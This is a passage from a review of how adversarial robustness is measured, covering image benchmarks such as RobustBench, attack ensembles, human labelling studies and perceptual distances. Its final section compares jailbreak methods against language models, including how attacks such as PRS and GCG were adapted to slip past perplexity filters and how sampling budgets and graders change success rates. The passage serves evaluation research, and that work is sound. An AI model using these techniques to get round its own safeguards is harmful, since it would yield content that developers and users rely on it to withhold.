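One run of a minimum-norm attack provides the whole curve. A fixed-budget attack such as AutoAttack provides one point per run.

### A public ranking at fixed budgets

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy at a single perturbation size. It has leaderboards for L-infinity and L2, and others for common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) identifies the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 in L-infinity as the one that papers report most often.

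Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. They accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero.
- The same image always produces the same output.
- The model doesn't run an optimisation of its own to classify an image.

Defences that break these rules often rely on gradient masking, and no standard test works on all of them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They also require a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though the copy need not be public.

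Anyone may submit an adaptive attack that lowers a model's score. The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack result and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. It ranks models by best known accuracy. AutoAttack gives a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All defence, on which 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced the accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%.

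The leading models in spring 2026 came from Bartoldson et al., Wang et al. and Xu et al.:

| Dataset and budget | Leader | Accuracy without attack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Wang | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | Wang | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | Xu | 78.62% | 59.68% |

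Bartoldson et al. used 300 million synthetic images in training. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04% and ranked 79th of 99 entries on the same leaderboard. No entry there was published after 2024, so more robust models may exist that nobody has submitted.

Adaptive re-tests decided first place on both L-infinity leaderboards for the CIFAR datasets. MeanSparse is a method that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. Its developers applied it to several models near the top of the rankings, and the results on RobustBench were:

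| Original model | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy by one to two points each time. Each gain became a loss when the models were re-tested using Auto-PGD with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function for parts of a model that have no usable gradient. None of the three entries is marked as potentially unreliable, so the Square Attack warning missed them all. The warning did work for a network based on differential equations, which RobustBench marks as potentially unreliable and whose robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

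### An attack ensemble for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the single perturbation size with a full curve, measured using an amount of computation that the tester sets in advance. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε for each image. The tester can also aim each attack at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, and most of the attacks can restart from random points.

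They build an ensemble step by step, each time giving more queries to whichever attack adds the most per query to the ensemble's attack optimality, the AttackBench score. They save the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble extends the one before it, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue later. They chose the allocation on 17 models and checked it on 13 others, where the average optimality differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

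DDN tied for first under L2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench but received no queries in the L2 ensemble, probably because the other attacks already found most of what it would have found. Under L0, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries.

To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any model in the pool reaches on each image. These distances describe an imaginary defence that matches the best model on every image. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

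DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the imaginary defence's curve

For Defences A and B, the largest distances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, with an average of 0.96. The DOI is therefore 0.70/0.96, or 73%, for A and 0.80/0.96, or 83%, for B.

Both areas equal average distances, and the denominator is the same for every model. The DOI therefore ranks models in the same order as their average smallest perturbation, a much older measure. The DOI does not require choosing one ε, but it gives equal weight to every ε up to the largest distance in the pool.

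Scionis and colleagues list the dependence on a pool as a limitation. This dependence affects the scores more than their order. A new, more robust model would enlarge the denominator and lower all existing scores by the same factor, leaving their order unchanged, but a stronger attack could change the order.

### How much the rankings change

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each model and distance. They ranked the models by robustness to AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks as ε varied. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

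Rank changes can make small differences look large. At an L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models were within 1.6 points of each other, or 16 images out of 1,000. At very small budgets, the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy.

Some of the changes were substantial, however. The table compares four CIFAR-10 models, from Rade et al., Wang et al., Jiang et al. and Maini et al., under L2. Both measures come from the same 12,000-query ensemble, so different attacks can't explain the differences in rank.

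| Model | Trained under | Accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | L2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Wang | L-infinity | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| Jiang | L1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

Jiang's model was 8 points behind Wang's at the standard budget but 14 points ahead on the DOI. Maini's model also overtook Wang's at a budget above 0.5.

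On ImageNet under L-infinity, a model by Rodriguez-Munoz et al. led one by Chen et al. by almost 9 points at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues describe this as the only L-infinity crossing they observed beyond the standard budget. But their results imply more crossings, because four other models lay between these two at 4/255. For the two to change places, each of the four must also have changed places with at least one of them.

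The rankings changed even more from one distance to another. These are the DOI ranks of some CIFAR-10 models, including one by Gowal et al. and two by Rade et al.:

| Model | Trained under | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Jiang | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Rade | L-infinity | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |

Gowal's model led under L-infinity but was in the bottom half under every other distance. Its first place also depends on the DOI, because at 8/255 it had 66.7% accuracy and two other models had almost 68%. The two models by Rade et al. have the same network design, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the distance used in training.

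The ImageNet rankings were more consistent. Three models by Singh et al., all trained under L-infinity, ranked in the top four under all four distances.

### Testing the ensemble against AutoAttack

At the standard budgets, the 12,000-query ensemble compared with AutoAttack as follows on the 13 models that played no part in building it:

| Distance | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Ensemble's average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
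|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack kept a small lead under L-infinity. With 1,000 images per model, 0.2 points is two images.

The largest improvement was on Rodriguez-Munoz's ImageNet model under L2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the ensemble left 15.5%. AutoAttack used an average of 2,204 queries per image and the ensemble used 12,000. But the 4,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy to 16.8%, so most of the improvement required less than twice AutoAttack's average.

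AutoAttack's average query count is also misleading, because the attack stops querying an image as soon as it succeeds. Across the tested models, its L2 query counts fit an estimate of roughly 9,700 queries for each image it fails to fool and 300 for each of the others. If that estimate is right, AutoAttack used more than 4,000 queries on every image it failed to fool. Extra computation on the difficult images therefore doesn't explain the smallest ensemble's advantage. That ensemble's attacks were probably better suited to this model under L2.

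By the same estimate, AutoAttack uses fewer queries than the 4,000-query ensemble when a model's robust accuracy is below about 39%, and more above that. On Rade's L2-trained model, AutoAttack reached an accuracy of 77.1% with 7,566 queries per image, and the smallest ensemble reached the same accuracy with 4,000.

Scionis and colleagues report a broader advantage for their ensembles when attacks are compared over whole curves. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. These results are weaker evidence than those at fixed budgets. AutoAttack provides no curve, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. They also measured optimality against the best distances found by their own pool of attacks, so AutoAttack's score does not improve when it finds adversarial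 examples closer than any the pool found.

The pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably test defences that obfuscate gradients or have components without usable gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, although the MeanSparse results show that this isn't always enough. The query limits also don't account for the computation needed to run every attack on the reference models to build the ensembles.

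### The case for a single budget

When papers report accuracy at one agreed perturbation size, readers can compare models from many papers without repeating the measurements. The result also measures robustness at the limit set by the threat model. If a developer claims robustness up to 8/255, accuracy at 20/255 neither supports nor refutes the claim.

The DOI includes every ε up to the largest distance on any image for any model in the pool. At the largest of these sizes, an attacker may have changed what the picture shows, so a model that keeps its original answer may be wrong.

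Testing at a single perturbation budget also takes less computation when models are weak, because a fixed-budget attack can stop at its first success, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a closer example.

These are good arguments against ranking models by the DOI alone, but they don't justify withholding the curve. The curve includes the standard budget, so readers can still compare models there. It also shows whether accuracy falls gradually beyond 8/255 or collapses at 9/255, which matters if an attacker might slightly exceed the assumed limit. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise testers to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their application. A developer could do this by fixing a range of budgets before the test and comparing models only within it.

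More queries can only lower a curve, so a tester can stop early and reject a new model if its 4,000-query curve is already below an established model's 12,000-query curve at every ε. For example, Scionis and colleagues reject Maini's model in favour of Gowal's under L-infinity. Gowal's model does better on their test, but this doesn't prove that it is more robust, because the curves are only upper bounds on robustness.

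## Whether these distances measure what matters

An argument in three steps connects robust accuracy, whether at one budget or along a curve, to reliability:

1. A change within the budget leaves the true label as it was.
2. A model that gives a different answer after such a change is therefore wrong.
3. A model that withstands these changes is therefore more reliable in use, especially against attackers.

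If a change within the distance budget turns an image of a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" is wrong, but the test counts its answer as correct. A high score is also weak evidence of security if attackers can do their damage with changes outside the budget.

### How people label images at equal distances

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports an online study for each of the three distances, with 399 participants in all. Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unmodified images, another saw images altered to fool a network by Mądry and colleagues but not people, and a third saw images altered to fool both. The two altered sets were about equally far from the originals.

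For L0, a team member edited one set of MNIST digits by hand to fool people, changing about 35 pixels on average, and JSMA produced the other altered set. For L2 and L-infinity, the researchers attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, guiding the attacks to produce one set with a high structural similarity index (SSIM) and one with a low SSIM. SSIM is a measure of image quality that broadly agrees with human judgement. The table gives people's average accuracy.

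| Distance | Size of the change | Unmodified | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two images at the same distance from an original can therefore look very different to people. The L0 result is the clearest, because participants were confident in their wrong answers. In the other two studies, confidence fell along with accuracy, so many of the pictures had probably become hard to recognise rather than come to look like something else.

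The L2 and L-infinity changes were also much larger than the standard budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

### Small changes that alter the true label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for changes that make people read an image as a different digit but leave the model's answer the same. For each MNIST digit, their attack slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits, then picks the closest match. The L0 version groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters, which can turn an 8 into a 3. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

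Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Budget | Automatic attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, about a fifth of the digits could be altered so that most people read them as a different digit. A model with perfect robust accuracy would have to give all of those altered images their original labels, and so get them wrong.

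Even a proof of robustness doesn't prevent this. Zhang and colleagues had certified that a network was at least 87% accurate at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defence, although they accept that the proof is correct. The proof concerns the original label, which people no longer considered right.

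Robust networks disagreed with people more often than an undefended network did. On the successful L0 examples, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time and an L2-trained network 27%, though these images lay outside the L2 budget it was trained for. At an L-infinity distance of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images and Mądry and colleagues' network on none. The L-infinity percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 images, which would make the gap seven images.

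Changing the budget can't fix the problem. Suppose an image has a neighbour with a different true label at distance 0.3 and another with the same true label at distance 0.5. A budget below 0.3 allows errors on the neighbour at 0.5, while a budget of 0.5 covers that neighbour but requires the model to mislabel the one at 0.3. A distance without this flaw would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

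They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks withstood such large changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies much larger changes that leave the model's label the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these larger ones.

### People's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller, but it also permits some changes that mislead people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their own network, which leads the RobustBench ranking with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified.

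The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

If people labeled the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computation. They conclude that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible and that a model with human-level performance would still misclassify about 10% of the images.

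The 90% figure is a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and it's based on the assumption that they would get the other 7,371 images right, though they didn't label them. Some of the shortfall isn't due to the attack. Accuracy on the 2,629 images was about 25% lower after the attack than before it. If that means percentage points, people misread about 11% of the originals, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points lost. However, AutoAttack targeted the network, so an attack designed to mislead people might lower their accuracy further.

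A model could score above 90% on the benchmark by giving the original label to images that people now read differently, but a higher score would then mean less agreement with people.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. Without the 727 invalid images, their network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. But their network had failed on every image they removed, so a ranking on the reduced set would favour it. An attack on another network would also produce different images, so a fair version of this test would need people to check the attacked images for each model.

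Such checks may become more important as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test in which a lecture audience saw two images attacked within 8/255 and chose the same wrong labels as the network. The audience had only a short list of labels to choose from, so the test adds little to the evidence from the CIFAR-10 study.

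Robust models still classify images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 models from RobustBench on images designed to make other models disagree. The models agreed with human participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Attackers who ignore the budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, dispute the inference from robustness to security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video to evade a copyright filter, because their viewers won't mind. Spammers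 who put their message in an image create it from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 13% of such images, so an attacker would need about eight tries on average.

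Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network outside its L-infinity budget. They changed only background pixels at least a short distance from the digit's strokes, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network and fooled it after a median of six queries. People can still read the digits in both cases, but the distances are so large that a budget covering them would also include images of other digits.

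Rotation has a similar effect. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly rotated and shifted. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual budget. People still see a dog and a horse, but the network classified them as "cat" and "truck". *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that L-infinity training doesn't protect models against such changes. It also lists attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically, such as those using printed eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects.

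People can also label images accurately despite some plainly visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered by a geometric mask that was among the most effective attacks on the tested models. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty.

### What a simple test can still establish

A simple test can expose a weak model even if passing it isn't informative. If real attackers can make every change within 8/255 and many others, a model's accuracy against them can't exceed its accuracy within 8/255. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes the related claim that robustness under these distances is the foundation for other kinds. This limit on accuracy doesn't apply to every attacker, because someone who can only put a sticker on a sign can't adjust each pixel of the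 camera's image.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagrees with his colleagues about the test set attack. He argues that ordinary test error doesn't reflect the conditions of use, and that an attacker benefits most from errors that are easy to find and repeat. He thinks developers should weight accuracy on ordinary and attacked images by how often they expect attacks. For example, suppose an undefended model has 95% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% on attacked ones, while a robust model has 87% and 44%. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs.

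An exact distance also makes comparison and proof possible. Two testers can check that their attacks had the same budget, and a verifier can calculate with a definite range for each pixel, which a rule such as "any change that preserves the content" does not provide. Gilmer and colleagues add that a distance lets researchers label new images automatically, by assuming that any image close enough to a labelled one has the same label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended this as a toy problem whose solutions might extend to harder ones, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions mostly have not.

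Some distances are better than others for labelling new images. Goodfellow's slides for *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) include a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, but the digit usually stays readable if the changes are random. L-infinity orders these two cases correctly, with distances of 0.996 for the pair and 0.3 for the noise. But as the label-changing digits show, a carefully chosen change of 0.3 can alter what people see.

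Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance is a perfect measure of human perception. They used L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had used them, and left the search for a better distance to others. An attack that finds smaller L2 changes is better at minimizing L2 whether or not people notice the changes, so their comparison of attacks doesn't depend on perception. But perception does matter when someone uses the result to argue that a model is reliable.

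### Perceptual distances

SSIM, the measure that Sharif and colleagues used to guide their attacks, also makes both kinds of mistake. Identical images score 1. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against the original, while photographs of two different animals scored 0.89. A noisy copy of one of those photographs scored 0.77 against the clean version, so by this measure the other animal was the closer match.

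Newer distances use neural networks. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through a trained network and compares the features, or intermediate outputs, that the network calculates. With the notation in *GreedyPixel* (2025) slightly simplified, the formula is

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ wₗ · average over positions of ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

Here φₗ denotes the normalised features at layer l, and the weights wₗ come from fitting the distance to human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel budget with an LPIPS budget and reports defences that also work against types of attack not used in training. DreamSim, a later distance, was trained on people's judgements of which of two images was more similar to a reference image.

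A perceptual distance of this kind can be attacked in the same way as a classifier. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes such distances as extremely brittle, even under imperceptible changes. Researchers have responded with more robust versions, including LipSim, which has a proof of robustness to changes within an L2 budget. The proof therefore relies on one of the distances that perceptual measures were meant to replace.

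Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoid neural networks. Their measure, Projected Displacement, asks how far a change moves an image towards a different true label. An unsafe direction is one in which a large enough step changes the true label. The threat of a perturbation r is

threat(x, r) = maximum over unsafe directions u of max(r · u, 0) / g(x, u)

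where u has length 1 and g is the distance to the nearest label change in that direction. Suppose that the only unsafe direction for a two-pixel image is (1, 0), with a label change at distance 4. The perturbation (1, 3) then has a threat of 0.25 and (3, 0) has a threat of 0.75, although the first is slightly longer in L2.

The exact formula requires knowing the true label of every possible image, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images with other labels. They report that the measure gives noise, blur and compression low threat values even when the L-infinity distance is large, and separates safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim.

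Matched comparisons are possible under both kinds of measure, but testers must hold more conditions equal. For LPIPS, they need the same trained network, weights and image scaling as well as the same budget. An attack must also bring each image back within the budget, and a neural network gives no simple formula for doing so, so a weak result may come from a poor approximation. This step is easier with Projected Displacement because its permitted changes form a convex set, so Muthukumar and colleagues could adapt AutoAttack and use it on models from RobustBench. Testers must still estimate the unsafe directions from the same training images, or the same budget would permit different changes.

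## Comparing attacks on language models, which have no agreed distance

Most published attacks on language models are jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Researchers usually compare jailbreak methods by attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests that a method gets the model to answer. Papers on image attacks report success rates for a stated distance metric and limit ε, but jailbreak papers have no such standard limit, so two success rates may describe attackers with very different powers.

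### Why distance from an original doesn't work

With images, the budget is meant to keep the true label unchanged. A language model, however, should withhold bomb-making instructions however the request is worded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no meaningful counterpart to the usual image budgets. The attacker can write a prompt from scratch, and it need not resemble a harmless one.

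Text also can't change by small amounts. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with nothing in between. Gradients are only a rough guide to which replacement might help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random and note that the best attacks often came from human experts. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

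Success is also harder to define than it is for a classifier, whose label is right or wrong, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Testers usually leave this to a grader, often another language model. People without specialist knowledge have trouble judging whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

### What testers can match instead

Six quantities can partly take the place of a distance:

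| What to match | What it limits | Attack that looks too strong if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens | The size of the edit | The one that may rewrite more of the request |
| Improbability of the text | How unnatural the prompt may look | The one that may use gibberish |
| Queries | How often the attacker may try the target model | The one with more tries |
| Samples | How many random answers the attacker may draw for one prompt | The one that draws more answers |
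| Computation | The work done by all the models involved | The one with a longer search or a larger helper model |
| Grader | What counts as success | The one whose failures the grader mistakes for successes |

Counting changed tokens is the closest equivalent of L0, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one token, while a paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if every token changes. Rando and colleagues mention limited edits to a sentence as a possible test problem, but say researchers have mostly preferred to study attackers without such limits.

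### A limit on improbable text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit how unnatural a prompt may be. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. From the counts, they estimate the probability p of each token given the one before it. Every count gets an extra 1, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't have a probability of zero. For eight tokens in a row, which form seven pairs, the perplexity is

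(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

With only two pairs, of probability 1/10 and 1/1,000, the perplexity would be √10,000 = 100. A higher value means stranger text.

A prompt is within the limit if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, as 99.9% of such runs in ordinary text do. This threshold serves as ε. It applies to each run separately, so the prompt can be any length, just as an L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every pixel.

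Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests, the same safety instructions for every model and the same grader. They then adapted each attack to the limit, trying several versions and keeping the best. The average success rates were:

| Attack | No limit | With limit, attack unchanged | With limit, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
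| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The published average for GCG in the middle column is 9%, but the results for the ten models average about 1%.

PRS and GCG search for effective tokens without regard to fluency, while the other three attacks were designed to produce more natural text. A tester who added the limit without adapting the attacks would have ranked PRS last. Once adapted, the attacks returned to their original order. On Llama 2 7B, the perplexity of PRS prompts fell from about 12 million to about 36,000, just inside the limit. As with image defences, testing with a fixed attack had made a filter look much stronger than it was. Stronger adaptive attacks also got past the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions in material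 that a model reads).

The limit still reduced some success rates. For example, PRS's success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 82% to 63%. A smaller test of 50 requests on that model used a stricter threshold, which 95% of ordinary text passes, and PRS succeeded at most about 25% of the time. Such a threshold would also reject many more harmless prompts.

The comparison puts all five attacks under the same perplexity limit, but each keeps its own stopping rule, so they don't get equal computation. Boreiko and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as twice the number of tokens processed times the number of model parameters, with more for computing gradients. They then plot success against this estimate. PRS had the highest success rate and used the least computation, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead. However, it starts from a ready-made template, and the estimate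 leaves out the work of developing one.

A perplexity limit also constrains some attacks more than others. It hardly constrains attacks like PAIR, which lost no effectiveness under the limit because its prompts were already fluent. The filter's effect also depends on the language of the request. When the researchers translated the 300 requests, it rejected 69% of them in Finnish and 29% in German, but none in Chinese.

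A neural language model could measure perplexity instead, but the scale would then depend on the model used. In a test on Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests under either kind of limit, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation under the neural one. A tester who stopped the attack early under the neural limit might have wrongly concluded that Llama 2 was more robust.

### Queries and repeated samples

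Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that was unequal in this way. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their method, which varies the settings for generating answers, and 31% for GCG. Their method drew 392 answers per request and kept the one that scored highest, while GCG got one answer, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which method is better.

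Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone. They drew 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified requests, at a setting that makes its output very random. The grader marked at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different grader. A new method that uses many tries should therefore have to beat plain repetition. But the 83% is a poor measure of danger, because some of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

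The limit on the number of answers can also change which attack ranks first. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave eleven black-box attacks at most 100 answers per request from the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second language model to improve its prompts, led after five answers with a success rate of 60.5%. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt, had 43.5%. After 100 answers, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A curve of success against the number of answers shows the ranking at each limit, as a robustness curve does for images.

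In their comparison, He and colleagues give every attack the same requests, grader and limit on answers from the target, and they use the same helper model for attacks that need one. They count calls to the helper model but don't limit them. ReNeLLM, the attack with the highest average success rate (98.7%), needed only 3.9 answers per request from the target, but many calls to its helper. Some attacks also never reach the limit on answers. CodeAttack has eight fixed templates, so it stopped after eight tries, with an average success rate of 90.7%.

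Which resource to match depends on the attacker. With default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, plus one final answer from the target. PAIR needs up to 60 answers each from the target and a helper model, or about 60,000 forward passes, not counting grading. These figures come from *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). GCG takes more compute, which matters to an attacker running a private copy of the model, but PAIR is riskier for one whose account may be blocked after too many suspicious requests.

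Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate, and reporting how success changes with the budget. The benchmark in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead runs each attack with the settings from its original paper and reports token use separately. Its results are useful for checking whether a published attack works as claimed, but less useful for deciding which attack is stronger. The budget also matters when comparing models. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that robustness rankings change with the number of samples.

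### How graders change the result

The simplest grader counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this method with a trained classifier and with a language model that checks whether an answer is specific and convincing. They tested eight attacks on three open models. These are the average success rates for three of them:

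| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two graders and last under the third. For one model, the researchers read the 50 answers that a scoring model had selected, and 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker. The results for DeepInception show that the language-model grader isn't always the strictest.

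Nguyen and colleagues also changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna, one of the three models. A rewriting attack led DeepInception by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 answers and DeepInception could draw only one. When each could draw up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal. The study used only 50 requests and reported no significance tests, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

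A grader can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time and the grader is right 80% of the time for both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader recognises 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, while the rates for the second model are 76% and 16%.

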